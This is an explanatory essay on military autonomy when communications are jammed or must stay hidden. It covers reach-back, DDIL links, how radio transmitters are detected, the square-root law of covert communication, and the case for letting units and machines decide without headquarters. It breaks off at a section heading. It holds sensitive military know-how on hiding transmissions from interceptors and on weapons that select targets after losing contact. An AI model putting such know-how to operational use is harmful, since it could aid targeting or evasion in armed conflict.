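# Autonomy and delegated decisions when military communications are contested

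## Contested communications, reach-back and the tactical edge

Armed forces use radio to connect units in the fighting with headquarters, intelligence analysts and computers far behind them. Military writers call communications contested when an opponent jams these links with noise, intercepts them, spoofs them with imitation signals, or destroys them. An opponent can also use a transmission to find the ship or vehicle that sent it. US planners expect such conditions in any war against a capable enemy, and proponents of autonomy conclude that forward units and their machines must make more decisions themselves.

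Suppose two warships, half a dozen uncrewed boats and a few drones are operating 2,000 kilometres from their headquarters. One of the drones films a vessel that may be hostile. The warships' crews could send the footage back by satellite for analysts to compare with their databases, then wait for permission to act. But a long transmission may reveal the group's position to an enemy with missiles in range, and waiting gives the other vessel time to move away or fire first. If the group stays silent, the crews must decide with the information they have. If the uncrewed boats have also lost contact with the warships, their software must make any decisions.

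The US Navy has had a mild version of this problem without enemy interference. In August 2025, about two dozen of its uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) sat idle off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Starlink, the commercial satellite network that connected the boats to their operators, had failed worldwide. The Navy intended the boats for a possible conflict with China.

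### Reach-back and the edge

Reach-back is a forward unit's use of data, analysis or approval from people and computers far behind it. The tactical edge is the forward end of that link, meaning the units, vehicles and sensors in or near the fighting. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the term to platforms, sites and people "operating at lethal risk" that depend on information systems and connectivity for survival while both are under high threat.

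Approval is harder to provide in advance than data or analysis. A unit can load maps and recognition libraries before it leaves port. It can also carry computers to run the analysis itself, although Pitstick, Novakouski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defining a Reference Architecture for Edge Systems in Highly-Uncertain Environments* that the small devices forward teams carry often cannot properly run software built for a data centre, especially AI. But a superior who will be out of contact has to grant approval beforehand, for situations that nobody has yet seen.

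Messages between the edge and the rear usually take more than one radio hop. A relay is a node that passes messages between others that cannot reach each other directly, such as a drone circling above a ridge with a platoon on either side. In a mesh network, every node can forward traffic and there is no fixed central station, so it may still be possible to route messages around a lost node. If enough nodes are lost, the network still splits into groups that cannot exchange messages, which engineers call a partition.

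### How a link fails

"The link is down" can describe quite different events, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

| Failure | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise at the receiver drowns the wanted signal | A stronger or more tightly aimed signal, another frequency, another kind of link |
| Interception and location | The link works, but an opponent reads the message or finds the transmitter | Encryption for the content; weaker, shorter and rarer transmissions, or silence, for the position |
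| Spoofing | A receiver or sensor takes a false signal for a true one | Proof of the sender's identity; checks of satellite navigation against other sensors |
| Destruction | A satellite, relay, antenna or ground station no longer exists | Spares and alternative routes |
| Distance and terrain | Range, hills or the curve of the Earth weaken or block the signal | Relays, satellites, long-range high-frequency radio |

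Some of these remedies work against each other. A ship that transmits at higher power to overcome jamming is easier to find. Extra relays extend the range but give the opponent more transmitters to look for. Encryption hides a message's contents but not the fact that someone sent it, so engineers treat low probability of intercept (LPI) as a separate goal with its own drawbacks. A transmission has LPI if an opponent is unlikely to detect, locate or exploit it. Spoofing poses a different problem because the link appears healthy. An operator will notice a blank screen but may steer by a plausible false position for hours.

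The usual military precaution is to have several links ready in a fixed order of preference. In *Beyond SATCOM*, written for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Logan and Heck (2026) warn that relying on commercial satellites exposes units to jamming, spoofing, cyber intrusion and delay, and that over-reliance creates a single point of failure. They recommend that units plan a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency link (PACE), with the fallback links built around tactical radios, and that exercises include "radio-only" periods without the satellite connection. This is sensible against jamming, destruction and breakdown. It does much less for a unit trying to avoid detection, because the enemy can detect tactical radio transmissions too.

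Links can also fail without any action by an opponent. According to a Navy safety report described by Marine Link, Starlink struggled in April 2025 tests to carry the data needed to control several boats and drones at once. The report also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. A supplier can also withdraw the service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls Starlink's owner SpaceX, had switched off access for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the risk was worth taking for a cheap service available almost everywhere.

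The US military uses the acronym DDIL for poor connections. Pitstick and colleagues expand it as "denied, degraded, intermittent and limited (bandwidth)", and Villasana (2024), in *DISA OCONUS Cloud*, uses nearly the same words for the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Department of Defense's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* (2021) uses "disconnected" instead of "degraded". A denied link carries no traffic, a degraded one carries it slowly or with errors, an intermittent one works only some of the time, and a limited one may be steady but carries little.

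The term DDIL describes how a link is failing but not why. A jammer, a hill and a failed satellite can all produce a denied link, so a commander cannot tell from the label alone whether to raise power, move or keep silent. How the link is failing matters more to software designers. On a limited link, a drone can send a vessel's type and position and keep the video aboard; on an intermittent link, it can store messages until contact returns; on a denied link, it has to work with the information it already holds. Pitstick and colleagues therefore expect a system for an actively denied network to have a different architecture from one for patchy but fast mobile-phone coverage. When contact returns, the Department of Defense wants users to rejoin the wider network without revealing their location, which is harder if a unit has a large backlog to send after hours of silence.

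### How forces came to depend on distant help

Much of the dependence on reach-back grew out of a deliberate programme. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Cebrowski and John Garstka set out network-centric warfare in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They argued that a force which linked its sensors, commanders and weapons, and gave them a shared picture of the battle, would act faster than its enemy and could do more with smaller units. *Navy Network-Centric Warfare Concept* (O'Rourke, 2001) described it to Congress as the Navy's central concept for transforming itself, which would link ships, aircraft and shore installations. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps objected to Cebrowski and Garstka's prediction of total dominance on the battlefield, for which they had drawn on studies of business.

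The 2003 invasion of Iraq showcased the theory. In *Network Centric Operations*, a review for the Congressional Research Service, Wilson (2007) cites a trade-press figure that coordinating an attack on a target took as much as four days in the 1991 Gulf War and about 45 minutes in 2003. About 16 Predator drones and one larger Global Hawk flew in the campaign, and command centres in the United States could control all of them by satellite. Troops praised Blue Force Tracker, a terminal that continuously transmitted its position by satellite so that friendly units would not fire on each other. However, an enemy able to locate transmitters could use those signals to find the units.

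Bandwidth was already so short that officers sometimes unplugged radio or computer equipment to let urgent messages through. In April 2003 a large Iraqi force surprised a US battalion because intelligence databases could not update fast enough. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that by 2010 the Army's supply of effective bandwidth would meet only about a tenth of peak demand. Wilson traces these troubles to a shortage of capacity. He also reports the view that experience against Panama, Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan could mislead, since all were weak opponents. He warns that later opponents might jam satellites or attack their ground stations. The 45-minute figure therefore shows how a network can perform with little interference.

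Proponents of network-centric warfare promised "self-synchronization", in which units do what needs doing without traditional orders. But the networks that show a squad the whole battle also let distant generals watch the squad. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that commanders who can reach almost every subordinate are tempted to control their movements directly. They argue that this erodes mission command, the practice of giving subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and letting them choose how to do it. Their argument rests on history and doctrine, not on measurements of how commanders behave. The practical worry is that people used to asking for direction may be slow to decide when they lose contact. Software has a similar weakness. According to MITRE's *Tactical Edge Characterization Framework Volume 1*, many common designs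 assumed constantly available networks with unlimited bandwidth and little delay, which tactical units often lack.

The war in Ukraine has made fragile communications links a daily problem. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that drones account for roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. It takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which the paper calls a tether, and they crash or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it. Ukraine has nevertheless continued to use networks. Its Delta software, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic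 sensors and civilians into a common picture. CSIS reports that even Russian military theorists have named Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Ukraine's experience supports the case for better shared software as strongly as the case for more capable machines at the edge.

Distance makes communication harder in the Pacific, where a ship far beyond the horizon from its headquarters needs a satellite, a relay or high-frequency radio to reach it at all. US planners have long had reason to think China might interfere with satellites. Wilson cites news reports from 2006 that China had fired lasers at US spy satellites over several years, with unknown success. Those were imaging satellites, not communications satellites, but China's interest in disabling US spacecraft was plain. The Department of Defense's 2021 strategy called access to information over DDIL links the most significant challenge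 for users overseas, and said that relying on reach-back to data and AI in the United States complicated this further. It proposed putting more computing power and data in the theatres while keeping the connection home.

### Three meanings of autonomy

People who want machines to work without a communications link usually ask for "autonomy", but the word covers at least three abilities. A machine may move by itself, as a boat does when it keeps its course and avoids other traffic without a pilot. It may choose its tasks, as a relay drone does when it leaves its station to reconnect two groups that have lost contact. Or it may choose what to attack. US policy uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for a weapon with this third ability, which can pick its targets and attack them with no more input from its operator after someone has switched it on.

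A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A cruise missile can find its own way to a target that a person picked days earlier, and a gun fixed to a ship's deck can select incoming missiles without moving anywhere. A broken link does not justify all three abilities equally. If jamming cuts off a supply boat, that is a good reason to let the boat navigate by itself and perhaps to let it pick another port, but not to let it pick targets.

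The boundary is less clear when software assigns the tasks. A program that assigns search areas to drones is choosing tasks, but if one of the tasks is to strike a particular vehicle, the program has also chosen a target. CSIS therefore argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that directs the munitions. The paper is inconsistent about how far the technology has come. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself from launch to strike, with Russia's V2U the nearest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The more modest claim, that navigation aids and automatic target recognition are routine in Ukraine, is safer to rely on.

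A person is "in the loop" when the machine must wait for their decision before taking a given step, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it.

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop, a person working from somewhere else needs a communications link to the machine. If the link fails, a machine with a human in the loop halts at the step that needs approval. A machine with a human on the loop may carry on, and the supervisor loses the power to stop it just when something has gone wrong. What the machine does next depends on its lost-link behaviour, which its makers or operators have programmed in advance. It may return home, wait, continue or shut down. Simonetti and Tripodi expect military decisions to go on requiring a human on the loop, and CSIS expects people to move from remote control to that role. When communications are contested, a distant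 supervisor can fill the role only while the link works.

The argument for autonomy in these conditions therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Why should forward units and their machines decide locally when a force could instead try to hide, strengthen or duplicate the link? What would a relay, ship or weapon have to do for itself once contact is lost? What does a commander risk by delegating decisions to machines that nobody can correct or call back?

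## How a radio transmission is found, and what hiding it costs

A force that wants to keep its distant headquarters involved in decisions can try to hide the radio link from the enemy. There are many ways to do this, but nearly all of them reduce the link's range, data rate or reliability.

### One signal, two receivers

A unit's transmission reaches the intended receiver and anyone else within range. In free space, with no ground, buildings or weather in the way, the power S that a receiver collects is:

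S = P × G × g × (λ / 4πR)²

P is the transmitted power, R is the distance and λ is the wavelength. G is the sending antenna's gain towards the receiver, which is how many times more strongly it radiates in that direction than an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The receiving antenna's gain towards the sender is g. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter.

The formula applies equally to an interceptor, with a different distance and different gains. Every receiver also has a sensitivity, m, the weakest signal with which it can do its job. Setting S equal to m gives the greatest range at which a receiver works. Dividing the interceptor's range by the friendly receiver's range, with the subscript i for the interceptor's values, gives:

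Rᵢ / R = √[ (Gᵢ / G) × (gᵢ / g) × (m / mᵢ) ]

A unit that wants to hide needs this ratio to be as small as possible. In the 1994 doctoral dissertation *Detectability Models and Waveform Design for Multiple Access Low-Probability-of-Intercept Networks*, Mills inverts the ratio and adds terms for weather and jamming.

Gᵢ / G is how strongly the sending antenna radiates towards the interceptor, divided by how strongly it radiates towards the friendly receiver. It is about 1 for an upright whip antenna, which radiates equally in every horizontal direction. Suppose a ship's antenna can reach a friendly ship up to 30 kilometres away, and radiates 1,000 times as strongly towards that ship as towards an interceptor with similar equipment. The interceptor then has to come within about a kilometre to detect the signal, whereas inside the beam it could detect it from 30 kilometres.

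The term gᵢ / g compares the two receiving antennas, and the sender cannot control the enemy's. A large dish collects more signal but covers only a narrow arc at a time, so its operators have to search and may miss a short transmission.

The sensitivities depend on each receiver's noise and task. A friendly receiver must recover the message, while an interceptor may only need to detect a transmission. Detection alone requires less signal (Prescott, 1993, *Performance Metrics for Low Probability of Intercept Communication Systems*). But the friendly receiver has the signal's pattern in advance and can use it to filter out noise.

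Transmitted power does not affect the ratio. Turning it down shortens both ranges by the same factor, so it hides a unit only to the extent that the link had power to spare.

### How an interceptor finds it

The simplest intercept receiver is a radiometer, which measures the total energy in a band over a set time and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed signals but increases false alarms. For given rates of false alarms and missed signals, the signal power a radiometer needs is roughly proportional to √(W / T), where W is the bandwidth it covers and T is the time it listens. Quadrupling the bandwidth therefore doubles the power needed, while quadrupling the listening time halves it. To detect transmitters that hop between frequencies, Mills describes using a bank of narrow radiometers, each covering one channel, which usually does better than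 a single wide one because each lets in less noise.

Once operators detect a signal, they can estimate where it came from. Two stations with directional antennas can each take a bearing, and the transmitter lies near where the lines cross. Several stations can also compare the signal's arrival times. Both methods work even when the message is encrypted.

In the Battle of the Atlantic during the Second World War, German submarines reported convoys by radio to a headquarters ashore, which directed other submarines to attack. Allied shore stations and escort ships took bearings on these reports, and the Allies used the bearings to steer convoys away or hunt the submarines. German operators shortened their messages to a few coded groups, but direction finders on the escorts could still get bearings on them.

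More recent cases are harder to verify. After a Ukrainian strike killed mobilised soldiers in their quarters at Makiivka on 1 January 2023, Russia's defence ministry said 89 had died and blamed the troops' use of mobile phones. The ministry had a motive to blame the soldiers, because officers had housed so many of them in one building. Even if the explanation is true, phones on a public network are much easier to find than a military radio built to avoid detection. Both cases show that transmissions can reveal where forces are, but they do not show how often an army finds well-disciplined units by their signals alone.

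A unit may never find out that its transmission has been detected. Mills observes that people on a jammed link know something is wrong and can change frequency, whereas interception is passive and gives no warning. He therefore assumes that detection of one link compromises a whole covert network. Several transmitters may also add up to a detectable signal when none would be detectable alone.

### Ways to hide, and their price

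**Lower power.** A radio can start at low power and increase it until the other end acknowledges the message. This avoids wasting power, but the receiver has to transmit too. It also leaves little margin, so rain, a hill in the way or mild interference may break the link. Relays can shorten each hop, which reduces the power each sender needs.

A directional antenna concentrates power in a narrow beam and sends less in other directions. Some power still leaks out to the sides in sidelobes, which designers try to suppress. Both ends have to know where to point and keep pointing as they move, and one beam cannot serve a scattered group. Mills notes that a high-gain antenna is usually larger than a whip antenna and harder to move or camouflage, so a unit using one may be easier to see even if it is harder to find by radio.

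**Spreading over a wide band.** The sender can multiply the data by a much faster pseudo-random code, which spreads the power so thinly that it may lie below the background noise, or hop between frequencies in a pseudo-random order. A receiver with the same code can reverse the process, but an interceptor without it has to cover the whole band and accept all the noise in it. Both ends need the secret code, accurate timing and a large amount of spectrum. Spreading the same power over 100 times the band cuts the intercept range only about threefold, because by the radiometer rule above the interceptor then needs just 10 times the signal.

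A unit can store its data and send it in a short burst, lasting a fraction of a second, at an unpredictable time. An interceptor may miss the burst because it is tuned to another band or pointed the wrong way. However, sending the same bits in less time takes proportionately more power, so an interceptor that is tuned to the right band and pointed the right way can detect the burst more easily than a slow transmission of equal energy. Messages also have to wait for the next burst, which rules out a live feed.

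**Frequencies that air absorbs.** Oxygen absorbs radio waves near 60 GHz by around 15 decibels (dB) per kilometre at sea level, and each 10 dB is a tenfold loss of power. This makes a short link harder to detect from far away. The signal loses about 7.5 dB to absorption on its way to a friendly vehicle 500 metres away, but about 75 dB on its way to an interceptor 5 kilometres away, on top of the ordinary loss with distance. The absorption also prevents the link from reaching a distant headquarters, and it gives no protection against an interceptor as close as the friendly receiver. *Modern Antennas and Microwave Circuits* (2019), a master's-level course text, adds that an antenna of fixed gain collects less power as frequency rises, so these links need high-gain antennas with narrow beams, which make it harder to communicate in all directions.

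Emission control means deciding which transmitters may operate, when and at what power. It covers radars as well as radios, so a ship that goes completely silent also sees less of its surroundings. A silent unit can still receive messages. In an opinion essay for the journal *Over the Horizon*, Blakeney imagines troops receiving one-way broadcasts from aircraft, satellites or high-frequency stations. A headquarters could send orders or permission to attack in the same way. But the silent unit cannot confirm receipt, ask questions or report what it has seen, so the headquarters would have to decide without the unit's latest information.

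### Why data rate matters so much

Another way to hide a signal is to send fewer bits. Each bit needs a certain amount of energy to stand out from the noise at the receiver, so a faster link needs more power. For a link spread over a wide band, engineers express the effect as spreading gain, which they also call processing gain:

spreading gain = bandwidth / data rate

A radio that spreads its signal over 100 MHz has a processing gain equal to that bandwidth divided by its data rate. The gain is 10,000 (40 dB) at 10 kbit/s but only 10 (10 dB) at 10 Mbit/s. The faster link has 30 dB less gain, so it needs 1,000 times the power to reach the same receiver with the same reliability.

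In free space, detection range grows with the square root of transmitted power, so 1,000 times the power gives an interceptor watching the same band for the same time about 32 times the range. Raising a slow link from 10 milliwatts to 10 watts would therefore extend the distance at which it can be detected from 1 kilometre to about 32 kilometres. Close to the ground, the received signal can weaken with the fourth power of distance instead of the square, and the range would then grow only about sixfold. The free-space figure is the better guide to what an aircraft overhead could detect.

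Compression and error-correcting codes can make up some of the difference. Compression reduces the number of bits to send, and a good code lets the receiver tolerate a weaker signal. Even with both, a video feed takes many more bits than a short text message.

### Hiding and resisting jamming

Spread-spectrum radios help with both hiding and resisting jamming, but designers set the power in opposite ways for each. An anti-jam link should arrive strongly, with plenty of margin to overcome interference, whereas a hidden link should arrive with only just enough power for the receiver to decode it.

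According to Mills, interest in hidden communications was strong in the mid-1970s, until US military planners gave priority to anti-jam protection. Research on hiding then received little attention until the late 1980s.

A waveform that resists jamming may still be easy to detect if its transmitter is powerful enough, so recent tests of jamming resistance do not show how detectable a radio is. *StormWave* (2026) compared several waveforms under deliberate interference, on the ground and in air-to-air flight. A wideband spread-spectrum waveform called HORNet performed best, although one type of interference could still disrupt it completely at close range.

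### The square-root law

Practical rules of this kind don't specify how much a sender can transmit before a patient interceptor notices. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a limit that engineers call the square-root law: in n channel uses, a sender can hide only a number of bits proportional to √n. A channel use is one opportunity to send a symbol, and more time or bandwidth provides more of them. Because of the square root, 100 times as many channel uses carry only 10 times as many hidden bits.

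A transmission is hidden if even the best possible detector does barely better than guessing. An interceptor can raise a false alarm when nobody is transmitting or miss a real transmission. If the interceptor guesses by tossing a coin, the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1. To stay hidden, the sender must keep that sum at or above 1 − ε for any detector, where ε is as small as the sender likes.

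The square root arises because an interceptor can average the received power over all n channel uses, and the random fluctuations in that average shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A longer transmission therefore lets the interceptor detect a smaller excess of power, so the sender has to reduce the power of each symbol in the same proportion. At such low power, the information in each symbol is roughly proportional to its power, so the total number of bits in n symbols grows as n × 1/√n, or √n. If the sender makes the number of bits grow faster than √n as transmissions get longer, either detection becomes almost certain or the friendly receiver can no longer decode the message reliably.

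A 100 MHz band provides roughly 200 million channel uses a second. If the interceptor receives the signal as well as the friendly receiver does, and ε is 0.1, the formulas in the proof imply that a sender with ideal coding can hide about 2,900 bits in one second, but only about 29,000 in 100 seconds. If an interceptor with similar equipment is ten times as far away as the friendly receiver, both totals rise about 100-fold, because that interceptor gets a hundredth of the power. The average rate still falls as the transmission goes on.

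The proof assumes that both receivers have steady Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and that the sender and friendly receiver already share a long enough secret, which is the only part of the system the interceptor does not know. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the same square-root growth for channels with a fixed set of symbols, as long as no mixture of transmitted symbols looks exactly like silence to the interceptor. The law also applies to spread-spectrum links. A wider band provides more channel uses, but the number of hidden bits grows only with the square root of the bandwidth.

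### When the law does not apply

An interceptor can recognise a tiny excess of power only if it knows how much noise to expect. If it is unsure of its noise level and only compares the received power with a threshold, a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n. However, *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) explains that if the interceptor can listen during quiet periods, it can measure its noise accurately, and the square-root limit returns.

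Sobers and colleagues therefore add a jammer whose power changes at random from one time slot to the next. The interceptor can then no longer use measurements from earlier slots to predict the noise in the current one. They prove that the sender can stay hidden from even the best possible detector while keeping its power constant, however long the message. The jammer does not need to know when the sender is transmitting, and it could even belong to the enemy if its power varies suitably. But a force that supplies its own jammer is operating a conspicuous transmitter that the enemy can find and attack. The jammer also adds noise at the friendly receiver.

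*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that when the noise level is uncertain, a sender can maintain a steady hidden data rate by accepting some small chance of detection, but the rate approaches zero as that chance does. Other exceptions to the square-root limit include hiding information in the timing of packets in a queue, which the survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions. If an interceptor does not know when or on what frequency to look, the sender can hide more bits by a constant factor, but the square-root limit still applies.

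A commander cannot easily tell which of these conditions applies. The strict law is pessimistic for the sender because it assumes an unusually well-informed enemy. A unit that counts on more than the law allows has to guess what the enemy does not know.

### Tests of hidden links

In *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first test of the law on radio equipment. They connected four radios with coaxial cable: a sender, a friendly receiver, an interceptor and a noise generator. The sender transmitted only in a small, random selection of time slots, which the friendly receiver knew in advance. They ran 1,000 trials at each of eight durations, from about half a second to under six seconds. They set the power so that, in theory, the interceptor would be wrong at least 43 per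 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They report that the measurements confirmed the theory.

The experiment also exposed practical problems. Ordinary radios stay synchronised by exchanging regular signals, which a hidden link cannot do. Bali and colleagues had to give all the radios a common clock and attach a reference pulse to every symbol. For links outside the laboratory, they propose stable timing sources such as atomic clocks. The sender also leaked a faint signal at its main frequency when it was set to stay silent, and stray signals at several times that frequency when it transmitted. They suggest filters and calibration to reduce both. The signals travelled through cable rather than air, so the experiment supports the theory but does not show that a radio on a moving vehicle would stay hidden.

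*Ultra-CAN* (2026) reports detection rates for a noise-like "chaotic" waveform intended for links between drones. At a signal level of 16 dB, a bank of narrow radiometers with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate detected the waveform 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76 and 84 per cent for two conventional narrowband signals. At 24 dB, the rate for the chaotic waveform rose to about 30 per cent. The waveform had no advantage over other signals of equal energy against a plain radiometer, which measures total energy. An established type of spread-spectrum signal had a slightly flatter spectrum, which leaves even less for a narrow filter to pick out. The results therefore support spreading in general more than they support this waveform.

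### What a hidden link can carry

For a spread-spectrum link with a fixed bandwidth, receiver and distance, the transmit power needed rises in proportion to the data rate, and the range at which the signal can be intercepted rises with the square root of the data rate. The figures below assume 100 MHz of bandwidth, free-space propagation and typical data rates for each kind of traffic.

| Traffic | Data rate | Spreading gain | Intercept range relative to 10 kbit/s |
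|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed speech | 2.4 kbit/s | 46 dB | 0.5 |
| Text and coordinates | 10 kbit/s | 40 dB | 1 |
| Heavily compressed video | 500 kbit/s | 23 dB | 7 |
| Good-quality video | 10 Mbit/s | 10 dB | 32 |

At 10 kbit/s, a 160-character text takes about an eighth of a second to send, and a position report with a vessel's type and heading takes less. A 200-kilobyte photograph takes 160 seconds, which gives an interceptor much longer to find the sender. Some machine-to-machine coordination is also possible. At 50 kbit/s, a planning figure used by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the gain is still 33 dB.

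A forward unit that has to stay hidden can usually tell its headquarters that it has found a hostile vessel, and where, but it can rarely send the continuous video that would let headquarters check the report. Live video is realistic only in favourable conditions, such as when the unit can send a narrow beam to a nearby aircraft with no enemy receiver in the beam's path.

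## The argument for deciding without reach-back

The limits on hidden links are part of a wider case for letting forward units decide for themselves, which runs roughly like this:

1. In a war against a capable opponent, long-range links will fail or will give away the position of whoever uses them.
2. Links that an opponent is unlikely to detect are short, slow or intermittent.
3. Many decisions in combat cannot wait for a better link.
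4. Decisions that need distant data or approval will therefore come too late.
5. Forward units must therefore make those decisions themselves.

If a warship loses contact with its headquarters, its captain can take over the decisions that headquarters used to make, so this argument does not require a machine to decide. It extends to the software of an uncrewed boat only if nobody can reach the boat over a link it can safely use. A crewed warship 20 kilometres away may well be able to reach it over such a link.

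### Who makes the argument

*Power to the Edge* (2003), by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, is the best-known case for local decisions. The book, published by the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program, argues that armed forces should move information and authority to the people who deal directly with events, instead of routing both through layers of command. But Alberts and Hayes expected these people to decide well because a good network would let them share the same picture of events and coordinate with each other. A unit that has lost contact can do neither, so the book supports delegation in general better than it supports delegation under jamming.

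Later writers assume the opposite. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in 2020 that opponents would cut forces off. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) expected opponents to contest communications and often deny them altogether. They criticised network-centric warfare for relying on commanders who could see and reach their whole force, and doubted that the US military could build or afford the network this would require.

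Some recent writers want machines that need no link. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, reserves the word "autonomy" for a machine that can complete a whole mission without human instructions, satellite navigation or any other outside data. He wants militaries to aim, within five years, for machines that choose their own missions. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

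He also notes that training a Ukrainian drone pilot to a basic level takes at least three months, a bottleneck that would remain even if every link worked perfectly. He reports that nearly 47 per cent of Ukraine's missions with uncrewed ground vehicles deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, and that a vehicle that loses its signal can leave a casualty stranded under fire. This risk is a strong reason to let the vehicle drive itself to safety, but not a strong reason to let it choose targets.

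The retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan do apply the argument to weapons, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that also appears as QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They foresee formations of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats that coordinate and attack within limits a commander has set, even after losing contact. They argue that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose," but would still leave decisions about escalation and political purpose to people.

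### Whether the links will fail

Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely expect jamming or spoofing to break a drone's control link within minutes of launch. But their main example of a successful attack relied on remote control. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade opened an assault near Kharkiv using only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones. Pilots in separate places controlled the machines and coordinated by watching shared video. The brigade lost none of them to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. They also write that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled. Remote control has therefore remained usable often enough under heavy jamming for both sides to rely on it.

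Most of this evidence concerns the link between a drone and a pilot a few kilometres away. As the drone flies towards its target, it gets farther from the pilot and closer to the enemy's jammers, so the link is often worst just before the strike. The link between a brigade and its headquarters is different, and Ukrainian units have kept sharing reports through the Delta software throughout the war. Ukraine therefore provides better evidence that attack drones lose contact with their pilots than that units lose contact with their headquarters.

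Nobody has comparable evidence from a war in the Pacific. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, predicted in CNAS (2021) that war between great powers would be far more chaotic, lethal and contested than the conflicts after the Cold War. But it drew a different lesson, that each side should make every effort to protect its own information systems and degrade the enemy's. Expecting attacks on communications links is a reason to defend them as well as to manage without them.

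The risk of detection is also a matter of degree. A transmission endangers a ship only if an enemy receiver picks it up and a weapon can reach the ship before it moves away. A captain might reasonably accept that risk for one short message about a major decision but refuse it for a continuous video feed. The argument is therefore strongest for routine decisions that would require constant transmission, and weaker for rare and important ones.

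### How long a decision can wait

Some combat decisions cannot wait for a reply from headquarters. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second, first seen 25 kilometres away, arrives in about 83 seconds. But an approaching ship with no long-range weapons, 50 kilometres away and moving at 20 knots, would take about 80 minutes to arrive, which may leave time to consult headquarters.

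The radio link accounts for little of the delay. A question and its answer spend only about half a second in transit, even through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up. Most of the delay comes from people studying the data and deciding, which is why coordinating an attack could still take about 45 minutes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force could shorten that by simplifying its approval process. Some decisions need distant approval only because the rules require it, and a superior can change those rules before a ship leaves port.

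Waiting for headquarters may be the better choice even when the opportunity to strike could be lost. Suppose a correct strike gains one unit and a mistaken one loses nine. A local decision-maker who is right 95 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 per strike. A headquarters with better data that is right 99 per cent of the time gains 0.99 − (0.01 × 9) = 0.9. If delay does no other harm, waiting is better as long as the target has more than a 56 per cent chance (0.5 / 0.9) of still being there. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that proponents of deciding without reach-back have to establish how often the opportunity disappears and how much worse the local decision would be. If the target may fire first, the case for acting at once is stronger.

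The need for speed and the loss of links are separate arguments, although Petraeus and Flanagan often combine them. If a weapon has to fire within two seconds, moving the decision from headquarters to the ship's captain does not help, because the captain is also too slow. The need for speed therefore supports automatic defences even when every link works. If a decision can wait ten minutes but the satellite link is down, the captain has plenty of time to make it.

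### When a person is still within reach

Communication links that are hard to detect have a short range, but that is enough to reach a person nearby. An uncrewed boat can aim a narrow beam at a warship 20 or 30 kilometres away and send a brief report, followed by a 10-kilobyte image that takes about eight seconds at 10 kbit/s. An officer on the warship can then approve or forbid an attack with a reply of a few bits.

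Approval of this kind does not guarantee an independent check. The officer sees a small picture and the boat's own description of the target, so if the software has mistaken a fishing boat for a patrol boat, the message may contain little to reveal the error.

Proponents can also reply that forces send uncrewed boats ahead to keep crews away from danger. If every boat needs a crewed ship within 30 kilometres, the force gives up part of that benefit. This is a fair point, but it means that the lack of a person in reach is partly the commander's choice and not only the result of jamming.

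| Situation | Who could decide | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed ship loses contact with headquarters | The captain | Delegation to a person |
| An uncrewed boat has a hidden link to a crewed ship | An officer on the ship, using short reports and small images | Delegation to a person nearby |
| A boat can receive broadcasts but must not transmit | A distant commander, without the boat's latest information | Permission or recall from a distance |
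| A boat has no contact in either direction | Its software, or nobody until contact returns | Delegation to a machine, if waiting would be worse than its likely errors |
| A missile is seconds from impact | Software, even with a crew aboard | Automation for speed, whatever the state of the links |

The loss of links directly favours a decision by software only when a boat has no contact at all, and even then the boat could wait or go home. One of the rules that Petraeus and Flanagan suggest would also make machines hold back from some attacks when they lose contact. A commander might let machines attack armoured vehicles in a set corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If the link fails, nobody can confirm those targets, so the machines may not attack them.

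### Context-centric command

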